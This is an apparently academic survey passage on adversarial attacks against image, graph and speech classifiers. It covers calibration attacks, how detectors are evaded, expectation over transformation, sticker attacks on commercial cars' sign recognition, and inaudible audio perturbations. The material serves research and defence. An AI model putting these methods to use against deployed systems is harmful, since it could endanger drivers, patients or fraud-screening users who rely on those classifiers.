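The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is zero when two feature directions are at right angles and moves away from zero as they overlap. Natural inputs activate few features at a time, so these overlaps add little to the reading of any one feature, but an attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, activating each at strength 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the "cat" reading, as much as activating "cat" itself at full strength. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but here it applies to features inside the network.

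Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy models that had to reconstruct 100 artificial features from 20 hidden units. These models store more features when fewer are active at once, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

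The evidence from a real network is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare versions of ResNet18 that differed in their adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust versions better, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, though there may be one. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while FGSM barely changed it. Despite the paper's title, Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be one cause among several.

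Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Their toy classifier adds up the evidence for each class and picks the largest total, so the researchers can calculate both the true class after any change and the best possible attack. The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity to the best attack of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions (1 would mean the same direction). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at every budget tested produced no adversarial examples. Attacks carried over to separately trained models 5% of the time when the input features were independent, but 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced the models to arrange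 their features in nearly the same way.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer inserted before the final step. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100. Interference therefore explains much about attacks on networks with a very narrow layer, but far less about attacks on those with a wider one. The 2-dimensional layer was also a severe restriction, as the CIFAR-10 network that used it had a clean accuracy of only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the one with 10 dimensions. Compression may be less extreme in practice. For example, ResNet-18 uses 512 dimensions to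 distinguish a thousand ImageNet classes.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with fragile features. When a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones was adversarially trained, it dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. With fewer features to store, it needed less superposition. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, while the attack could move an input by a total distance of roughly 1, enough to overwhelm any weak feature. The toy model also reconstructed its inputs instead of classifying them. The result therefore suggests a hypothesis about image classifiers but is not yet evidence about them.

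The explanations are largely compatible. Linearity explains how small changes add up, fragile features explain why networks become sensitive to certain changes, and superposition describes how those sensitivities might arise inside a layer. The fragile-features explanation has the best support from real images. All the experiments that change superposition directly and observe robustness use toy models, so its contribution to the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers remains unknown.

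### Where the confidence comes from

A small change can move an input across a decision boundary without producing a confident error, so high confidence needs a separate explanation. It arises partly because the softmax formula compares the classes with one another and does not measure how familiar the input is.

Training tends to widen the gaps between logits. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the correct class's logit minus the other's. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a gap of 5 gives 0.0067, and a gap of 10 gives 0.000045. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by widening the gaps on examples the network already gets right. Wider gaps also raise the network's confidence when it is wrong. Doubling the weights of the linear cat-and-dog classifier would change none of its answers, but would raise its confidence in the attacked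 image's wrong label from 95% to 99.8%.

Adversarial training reduces the number of errors a classifier makes, but the classifier may still be confident in those that remain. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training cut an MNIST network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it misclassified an example.

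### Far from the training data

ReLU networks also become more confident as inputs move far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this by multiplying an input x by an increasing number α. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions, so the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and softmax turns it into a confidence approaching 100%. For example, with two classes and a gap proportional to α, a gap of 1 (73% confidence) when α is 1 becomes 10 (over 99.99%) when α is 10.

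Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence as an input moves away from the training data. If it halves all the logits, the input has to move about twice as far to reach the same confidence. The logits of RBF networks, by contrast, even out far from the training examples, so these networks give every class about the same probability. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that FGSM made an RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST images, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. However, developers rarely use RBF networks for images because these networks generalise poorly.

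Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it assumes that inputs can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. It also concerns inputs far from the training data, whereas a slightly altered panda image is close to it. The theorem shows that high confidence does not mean an input resembles the training data, but a classifier's confidence on a typical adversarial example has more to do with sensitive features and wide logit gaps.

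Even within the permitted pixel range, networks can confidently classify images that show nothing recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes a population of images and keeps the one that gets the highest confidence for each class. Within 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable images that an MNIST network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

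The ImageNet network was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels individually, median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 of the thousand classes reached 99%. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The patterns often contained a distinctive part of the object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". In many images, removing some copies of a repeated part lowered confidence slightly. The network apparently responded to parts that distinguish a class, even when they didn't form a whole object.

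Fooling images belong to none of the network's classes, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to an MNIST network, but an evolutionary algorithm still found new ones after many rounds of retraining. Hein and colleagues found that training a network to give low confidence on noise images left it highly confident on slightly altered versions of them. They got better results by searching near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and training on that.

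### What calibration leaves out

Even perfect calibration on natural inputs does not guarantee anything about inputs that an attacker chooses. The ear-and-fur classifier, for example, computes exact probabilities, so it is perfectly calibrated on natural animals. A natural animal with an ear reading of +1 and a fur reading of −0.1 is a dog 99.8% of the time. An attacked cat can have the same readings, and the classifier also gives it a 99.8% probability of being a dog. If the attacker lowers every cat's fur reading by 0.2, accuracy on cats falls from 98.7% to about 9%. The classifier would still get a perfect score on a calibration test with natural animals, because the attack changes neither the classifier nor the test data.

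### Are overconfident models easier to fool?

Galloway and colleagues argue that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable, because it has more capacity than its training data can constrain and so behaves arbitrarily between training examples. They recommend smaller models, fewer bits per weight, and strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

Galloway and colleagues' own results give the claim limited support. They started from noise and adjusted it to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network and two that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD all reached 100% confidence on unrecognisable images, even though adversarial training had made the defended networks far more robust. Galloway and colleagues' small network, which combined PGD training with weight decay, reached only 28.6% to 53.6% confidence on its generated images.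 But its accuracy under a PGD attack was about 40%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network, and its accuracy on clean images was more than 30 points lower than that network's. On ImageNet, reducing the number of bits in a ResNet-18 made almost no difference to its error rate under the weakest FGSM attack, which was 97.9% at full precision and between 96.8% and 97.9% in the reduced versions.

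Overconfidence cannot create adversarial examples. Temperature scaling can lower an overconfident network's confidence without changing any predicted class, so the network will still misclassify every altered image it misclassified before. Overconfidence and vulnerability may still share causes, such as too much capacity for the available data.

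## Can confidence be attacked on its own, and can it reveal an attack?

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence in an input without changing its answer. Anyone who monitors only accuracy will see nothing wrong, but the confidence no longer shows which answers to trust. Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrated such an attack in 2021. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) named this type of attack and tested four versions of it.

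### Four calibration attacks

Each attack keeps the predicted class k fixed and changes p_k, the probability the classifier gives it.

- An underconfidence attack minimises p_k − max over j ≠ k of p_j, which is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up.
- An overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p_k.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises the confidence of wrong ones.
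- A random confidence attack picks a target between 1/K and 100% for each input, where K is the number of classes, and moves the confidence towards it.

Obadinma and colleagues based the black-box versions on Square Attack, but rejected any step that changed the predicted label. They also dropped Square Attack's striped starting pattern because it tended to change the label. They attacked 500 test images from each dataset, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 steps per image. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The attacks left its accuracy unchanged, at 88.1% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and 97.2% on German traffic signs.

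| Attack | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Average confidence | ECE, traffic signs | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.019 | 98.0% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.396 | 59.1% |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.029 | 99.8% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.419 | 59.7% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.399 | 59.9% |

The maximum miscalibration attack does the most damage, but the attacker has to know which answers are wrong. In theory it can raise the ECE to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. On CIFAR-100 that limit is 0.99, and the attack got a little over halfway there in 1,000 steps.

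ECE is a poor measure of the overconfidence attack. If every prediction reaches 100% confidence, the ECE equals the error rate, which is under 3% for the traffic signs, so the attack looks almost harmless in the table. But a confidence threshold is meant to catch those few errors, and after the attack nearly all of them would pass it.

Obadinma and colleagues mention software that helps radiologists by tagging chest X-rays as normal when it is highly confident. Suppose a hospital let an X-ray skip review if the software labelled it normal with at least 95% confidence. If the software wrongly labelled a diseased lung normal with 70% confidence, a radiologist would still see the X-ray. An overconfidence attack that raised the confidence to 99% would make the X-ray skip review. An underconfidence attack on healthy patients' X-rays would send every X-ray to the radiologists, and the software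 would save them no work. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* that operators of critical systems often monitor calibration as well as accuracy. An attacker could spoil the calibration figures just to get the model taken out of service.

Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence and tried to change that confidence by ten points. On CIFAR-100, lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. On the traffic signs, the averages were 11.7 and 98.5. The softmax formula accounts for part of the difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% requires narrowing the logit gap by 0.8, while going to 99% requires widening it by 2.4.

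The attacks transfer to other models but lose much of their strength. Underconfidence examples built on a vision transformer raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.051 to 0.104 with Square Attack and to 0.196 with PGD. Attacking the ResNet directly gave an ECE of 0.540.

### Spreading the doubt over every class

The underconfidence objective reaches its minimum when the two leading classes tie, even if each has nearly 50%. An attacker who wants lower confidence has to spread the probability over all the classes. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, do this by minimising

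−ln p_y + λ × (−(1/K) × Σ ln p_k)

The first term rewards the correct class y, the second rewards an even spread of probability, and the weight λ balances the two. At the minimum, the correct class has probability (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ). With ten classes and λ = 5, that is 25%, against 8.3% for each of the others. A larger λ would lower the confidence further, but it would also narrow the gap between the correct class and the others, so the attack would change more labels by accident.

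Cheng and colleagues call this an inverse attack because it keeps the classification correct while lowering the model's confidence. In their example, a ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. After the attack, it still classified the photograph as a Samoyed, but with 2.3% confidence, the highest of a thousand very low probabilities. An ordinary attack with the same budget changed the classification to "Eskimo dog" with 76% confidence. Because the inverse attack targets the true class rather than the predicted one, it can also correct a mistake. In another example, it changed a confident wrong classification of "water tower" to the correct one, with 4.7% confidence.

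The Samoyed example shows that such a collapse is possible but gives little idea of how often it happens, because it is a single chosen image and the preprint is unfinished, with two of its results tables still empty. The attack also barely transferred to other networks. It opened an average gap of up to 0.72 between accuracy and confidence on the network it was built for, but the gap on other networks was at most 0.07 and in the opposite direction.

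### Graph networks

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended calibration attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network, such as bank accounts, using their connections, such as payments. In the paper's example, a fraudster deals with both honest and fraudulent accounts, and his fraud score falls from 99% to 60%. The system still labels him a fraudster, but the score is now too low for it to act without human review.

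A connection in a graph is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and a single change can overshoot and flip the label. To limit this, the attack pushes the probabilities towards an even spread. It also uses the gradient to estimate which changes would flip the label, and ranks those lower. If the label flips anyway, the attack switches to restoring it. It also keeps several altered graphs as candidates instead of just making the best change at each step.

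In a test on 100 accounts or other points, the attack succeeded every time and lowered confidence by an average of 0.36. A direct adaptation of the image attack succeeded 76 times and lowered confidence by an average of 0.29. Changing connections at random lowered it by 0.24, so much of the effect comes from these networks' sensitivity to any change. With temperature scaling in place, the full attack raised the ECE from 0.045 to 0.089 on Cora and from 0.055 to 0.135 on PubMed, two collections of linked scientific papers. These increases were far smaller than those in the image experiments.

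Dang and colleagues argue that more accurate models, and datasets with more classes, are more exposed. For underconfidence, the reasoning is simple. An ideal attack lowers every confidence to 1/K and changes no answers, so

ECE = accuracy − 1/K

An attack that lowers confidence can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model with 90% accuracy to 0.57 with three classes and 0.88 with forty. The error can be larger for a more accurate model, because the attack can lower confidence in more correct answers, and for a model with more classes, because confidence can fall further.

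They claim the same for overconfidence, but their formula cannot hold for ordinary ECE. A model that is always right and always 100% confident has an ECE of 0, but the formula gives 1 − 1/K. The ordinary ECE after an ideal overconfidence attack is 1 − accuracy, so more accurate models are less exposed to it. The underconfidence result is also only an upper bound, which real attacks may not approach. With temperature scaling, the attacked ECE was only 0.016 on OGBN-Arxiv, which has 40 classes, but 0.135 on PubMed, which has three.

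### Rejecting low-confidence inputs

Confidence is easy to manipulate, but it can still help reveal an attack, because an attacker who wants a wrong answer must also get it past the defender's checks. The simplest check rejects any input whose confidence falls below a threshold, or passes it to a person. This stops attacks that end at the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, but does little against those that continue past it.

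In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a network to assign low confidence to attacked images, so that a threshold can reject them. Ordinary adversarial training instead trains a network to classify attacked images correctly, and it carries over poorly to attacks not used in training. Although they trained only on L-infinity attacks, their network also became more robust to larger changes and to attacks measured by other norms. It was also more accurate than a network trained with ordinary adversarial training.

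Stutz and colleagues tested the defence with seven attacks, using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 iterations. They rewrote the attacks to maximise confidence directly and counted the worst result across all seven. Attacks that aim only for a wrong label would have made the defence look better than it was. The result is experimental, so a stronger attack might still find confident errors that these seven missed.

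When a classifier rejects low-confidence inputs, an attacker can also aim to have valid inputs rejected. Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Cheng and colleagues found that networks trained to be unsure about altered images, including ones trained with Stutz and colleagues' method, were more sensitive to attacks that lower confidence. Such training teaches a network to lower its confidence when an image changes slightly, so an attacker can use small changes to get valid images rejected.

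### Temperature scaling under attack

Guo and colleagues' temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out data. T is the same for every input, so the method corrects a model that is generally too confident but cannot identify an altered input.

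Temperature scaling hinders an attacker only a little, as the linear cat-and-dog classifier shows. A 95% threshold requires a logit gap of 2.94, which the attacker reached by changing each pixel by about 1%. Setting T = 2 raises the required gap to 5.89 and the change to about 1.6%. But it also lowers the confidence for the unaltered cat photograph from 88% to 73%, and many unaltered photographs that used to pass the threshold will now fall below it. If the defender lowers the threshold to 81% so that the same photographs pass again, a 1% change is once more enough. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so it cannot help a threshold separate attacked inputs from unaltered ones.

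Obadinma and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-100 agree. The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 with temperature scaling from 0.034 to 0.643. Without temperature scaling, the attacked ECE was 0.606.

They did better with compression scaling, their own method, which moves all confidences into a narrow range near the top. It cut the attacked ECE to 0.218 on CIFAR-100 and 0.097 on the traffic signs. The method relies on the model being accurate, so high confidence is usually justified. A lower ECE doesn't necessarily restore the information a reviewer needs to choose which answers to check. For example, a classifier that is right 97% of the time and reports 97% confidence for every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

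### Separate detectors

A defender can also leave the confidence alone and train a second model to recognise altered inputs. Obadinma and colleagues tested three such detectors. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense, which examines frequency patterns, correctly classified 98.0% of inputs as altered or natural when the attack was ordinary Square Attack. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% on underconfidence attacks and 50.5% on overconfidence attacks, the latter about the same as guessing. The accuracy of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal activity lies from what is typical of a class, fell from 98.9% to 80.5% and 74.8% respectively.

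SpectralDefense still reached 90.0% on overconfidence attacks made with PGD. But many of the attacks went undetected because they had a different goal, even though none were designed to avoid the detectors.

An attacker who knows the detector can include it in his calculation. If D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score and t is the class he wants, he minimises

L(x′, t) + c × D(x′)

The first term pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer, the second keeps the detector from flagging the input, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If D has usable gradients, PGD needs no other change. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), defeated ten published detectors by designing new loss functions for them. A detector's success against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who has studied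 it.

### Does adversarial training cure overconfidence?

Adversarial training seems to make networks less overconfident on natural images, but it can make them underconfident instead. Emde and colleagues compared networks with ordinary and adversarial training, then attacked them to raise or lower their confidence without changing any label. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, calculated with the same number of predictions in each bin.

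| Dataset and training | Unattacked | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.06 | 5.19 | 11.87 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.69 | 11.92 | 25.59 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.70 | 23.72 | 25.17 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.03 | 0.91 | 13.54 |

Before any attack, the adversarially trained networks were much worse calibrated than the ordinary ones. Raising their confidence reduced the calibration error, almost to zero on ImageNet, which implies that they had been underconfident. They were also more robust to attack. On ImageNet, lowering confidence added 4.5 points to the calibration error of the adversarially trained network, compared with 21.5 points for the ordinary one.

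Obadinma and colleagues found a similar pattern in three of the most robust CIFAR-100 networks then available. Their ECE was between 0.137 and 0.190 before the attack, and the maximum miscalibration attack raised it only to between 0.209 and 0.248. Their calibration was stable but poor, and their accuracy was at most 69%, compared with 88% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

However, Emde and colleagues cite Grabinski and colleagues (2022) as finding that robust models are better calibrated, so the effect probably depends on the models and the inputs used to test them. The adversarially trained networks that Galloway and colleagues tested were 100% confident about unrecognisable images, so caution on natural images does not extend to every input. Developers who want to use an adversarially trained model's confidence should measure its calibration again after training.

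### Certified calibration

A better attack might still defeat any of these defences. Certification tries to rule that out with a proof. Emde and colleagues start from a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the predictions. For some inputs to this classifier, existing theory guarantees that any change with an L2 size up to R leaves the predicted class the same and keeps the confidence between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

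They use these limits to bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The attacker cannot change any answer, so the worst he can do is push each right answer down to l and each wrong one up to u:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × (Σ (1 − l)² over right answers + Σ u² over wrong answers)

Suppose a classifier gives three right answers with confidence 0.8 and one wrong answer with confidence 0.65. Its Brier score is 0.136. If an attacker can lower its confidence in the right answers as far as 0.7 and raise its confidence in the wrong one as far as 0.8, the score can rise to 0.228 at worst.

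The guarantee covers only tested inputs for which the prediction itself can be certified, and only changes within the chosen L2 budget. The limits come from random sampling (100,000 noisy copies per input in the experiments), so they hold with high probability rather than certainty.

The same trick does not work for ECE, because ECE averages the predictions in each bin before it measures the gap. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide, and an attacker can move the confidence of one right answer between 0.55 and 0.75 and that of one wrong answer between 0.35 and 0.55. The Brier score is worst when both are at 0.55. They then share a bin with 50% accuracy and 55% confidence, so the ECE is only 0.05. If the attacker lowers the wrong answer's confidence to 0.49, the two fall into different bins with gaps of 0.45 and 0.49, and the ECE rises to 0.47.

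The attacker must therefore choose both a bin and a confidence within it for every prediction. With 15 bins and 2,000 predictions, there are up to 15²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of bins. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both yes-or-no choices and continuous values, and find an approximate solution in minutes. Their solver found errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient-based search did, but it cannot prove that it has found the highest, so the reported figure is an estimate of the bound and the true worst case may be higher.

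Adding up the largest possible gap for each prediction, ignoring the bins, gives a guaranteed upper limit on ECE. In the two-answer example, this limit is 0.50, close to the 0.47 the attacker achieved. But it is usually far too pessimistic. For a perfectly calibrated classifier that always reports 70%, the limit would be 0.42 even with no attack, although the actual ECE is zero.

Emde and colleagues also trained networks on attacks against calibration. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 1.0, the best certified accuracy was only 35% to 38%, and among the models that reached it, this training lowered the estimated worst-case ECE from 56.4% to 47.1%. With a budget of 0.05, certified accuracy was 83% to 86%, and the estimate fell from 10.9% to 10.0%. On ImageNet, the training improved results by only one or two percentage points.

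## What can be attacked in images, sound and sensor readings?

Most of the attacks described so far changed the pixel values of an image file and fed it directly to the classifier. An attacker has different options with a road sign, a spoken command or a laser echo, and those options depend largely on five properties of the input.

Pixel and sound sample values vary continuously, so an attacker can raise or lower them in small steps and follow the gradient directly, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as an advantage of attacking images. The number of values the attacker can change also matters. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000. An attacker who has the file can change all of them, but one using a sticker can change only the part of the picture it covers.

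Attacks also depend on which changes leave the meaning intact, how the input reaches the model, and what feedback the attacker gets. A file may arrive unchanged, while a printed picture passes through a camera the attacker doesn't control. An online service may return a score for every query, but a car may show only whether it has recognised a sign.

| Property | Image file | Patch or object | Sound | Lidar (laser ranging) |
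|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Nearly continuous | Nearly continuous, within the printer's range | Nearly continuous | Continuous distances |
| What the attacker can change | Every pixel | Only the surface he controls | Every sample of a file, or sounds added to a room | Points within the angle his laser covers |
| What leaves the meaning intact | Changes too small to notice | Markings that leave the object recognisable | Sounds too quiet to notice or hidden by louder ones | Any false reading, since the real scene stays the same |
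| Route to the model | Upload, perhaps with resizing or compression | Camera, at varying angles and in varying light | Upload, or speaker, room and microphone | Light received by the sensor |
| Usual feedback | Scores or labels | The system's behaviour | A transcript or an action | The vehicle's behaviour |

### Patches and altered objects

An attacker who has to work through a camera usually changes a small part of the scene a lot. The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows why this can work as well as changing every pixel slightly. Moving all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 took 5 off its logit. A patch covering 2% of the picture contains 200 pixels, and moving each by 0.5 has the same effect:

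200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5

People can see an adversarial patch, but it may look like graffiti or decoration. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Sharif and colleagues designed printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else. Eykholt and colleagues fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. A detector has to locate each object in a picture as well as name it, and it examines many overlapping boxes of different sizes. To hide a sign, the attacker must prevent detection in every box.

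Criminals have used much simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Some people wore masks, and others showed the camera pictures or videos of someone else. According to U.S. prosecutors, a man who used wigs got fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

### Expectation over transformation

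Early physical attacks were fragile. Kurakin and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when a phone photographed it almost straight on, but later tests found that such images often stopped working when the angle or distance changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the changes of view in the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises

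E[ln P(t | g(x′))] − λ × E[d(g(x′), g(x))]

Here g is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and E is the average over many of them. P(t | g(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class t after the transformation. The function d measures how different the altered and original images look, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At every step, the attacker draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and uses the average gradient to update the image.

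Because EOT averages the logarithms of the target's probabilities, a pattern that fails from even one angle scores poorly. If one pattern gives the target probabilities of 99%, 99% and 1% from three angles, and another gives it 65% from all three, their average probabilities are almost equal, at 66% and 65%. But their average logarithms are −1.54 and −0.43, so EOT scores the second pattern, which works from every angle, much higher.

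To attack a classifier with a solid object, the attacker changes the colours of the object's surface. Once the object's position, the camera and the lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and was right in 10. It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

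Two objects are a small sample, but a larger test in simulation gave similar results. Across 200 combinations of object and target class, the classifier chose the target class in an average of 83.4% of views. In both tests, the attackers had access to the classifier's gradients.

An adversarial image generally needs a larger change to work across a wider range of views. An image that only has to work when rotated by up to 30 degrees needs less alteration than one that also has to work when shifted and rescaled. Expectation over transformation (EOT) covers only the conditions that the attacker simulated, or conditions close to them.

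### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Researchers tested most sticker attacks on traffic signs on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three of them on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at a security conference in 2025). Each attack was meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The researchers could not see inside the cars' systems, so they designed the stickers using two substitute models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

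Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, making five combinations of car and sign. The researchers tested each attack on every combination with two substitute models, and drove past the sign three times in each of the ten set-ups.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Set-ups that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
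| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful set-ups worked on all three runs, and the other 28 of the 30 never worked, a failure rate of 93.3%. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. Transfer between academic models predicted the outcome poorly, as the attack with the best published transfer figure failed every time.

Three runs per set-up cannot rule out a moderate success rate. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail in all three runs about one time in twenty. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they based this on each brand's total sales after testing only one of its models.

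Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be one reason the attacks failed. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it was visible for just one second and then disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If there are ten such moments, all independent, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 35% chance of hiding it throughout (0.9¹⁰), while one with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

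When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. However, memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the stickers, since the only car that failed had memory and the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks. Poor transfer from the substitute models probably explains much of the difference.

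The three cars that recognised speed limits displayed the limit only after passing the sign, so an attacker watching the display would get one yes-or-no answer per drive. This makes the query attacks described earlier far harder, because they may need thousands of labels.

### Sound files

A speech recogniser makes a long series of classifications. DeepSpeech, an open-source system, divides a recording into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank. A decoder then merges consecutive repeated letters and removes the blanks, so "a a b _ _ b" becomes "abb".

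The system first converts the sound wave into a summary of the frequencies in each frame. The attacker can submit only a sound wave, so he has to find one that produces the summary he wants. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this by computing the gradient through the conversion, all the way back to the individual samples. They minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c × L(x + δ, t)

where x is the recording, δ is the added sound, t is the phrase they wanted and L is the recogniser's loss for that phrase. They also capped the loudness of δ and lowered the cap each time they found a solution. They measured loudness in decibels (dB) relative to the recording:

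20 × log₁₀(largest sample of δ / largest sample of x)

In a test on 100 recordings, with ten wrong phrases chosen for each, the speech-to-text system DeepSpeech transcribed every altered recording exactly as the chosen phrase. The added sound averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, so its peak was 2.8% as high. 95% of the changes fell between −45 dB (0.6%) and −15 dB (18%). The same method could make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with added sound averaging −20 dB, or transcribe speech as silence.

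A second version of the attack reduced the average distortion to −38 dB by giving up some confidence. The original loss kept raising each letter's probability even after that letter was the recogniser's top choice, whereas the new loss stopped at that point. The resulting recordings often failed to produce the exact phrase when the recogniser used a more thorough decoder.

All these attacks needed white-box access, and the researchers fed the files directly to the recogniser.

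### A limit based on hearing

Peak loudness is an imperfect guide to what people hear. A loud tone masks quieter tones close to it in frequency that would be obvious in silence. A single limit on peak loudness for the whole recording is therefore too loose in some places and too strict in others. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) cites evidence that attacks with such limits may be too constrained to produce whole sentences, which led researchers to use models of hearing instead.

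A hearing model calculates a threshold M for each frequency at each moment, below which the recording should hide any added sound. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, adds a penalty to the recogniser's loss whenever the attack exceeds the threshold:

L(x + δ, t) + λ × ‖max(F(δ) − M, 0)‖₂

F(δ) is the strength of the added sound at each frequency and moment. Added sound below the threshold is not penalized, so the attacker can add sound up to the limit that the recording allows.

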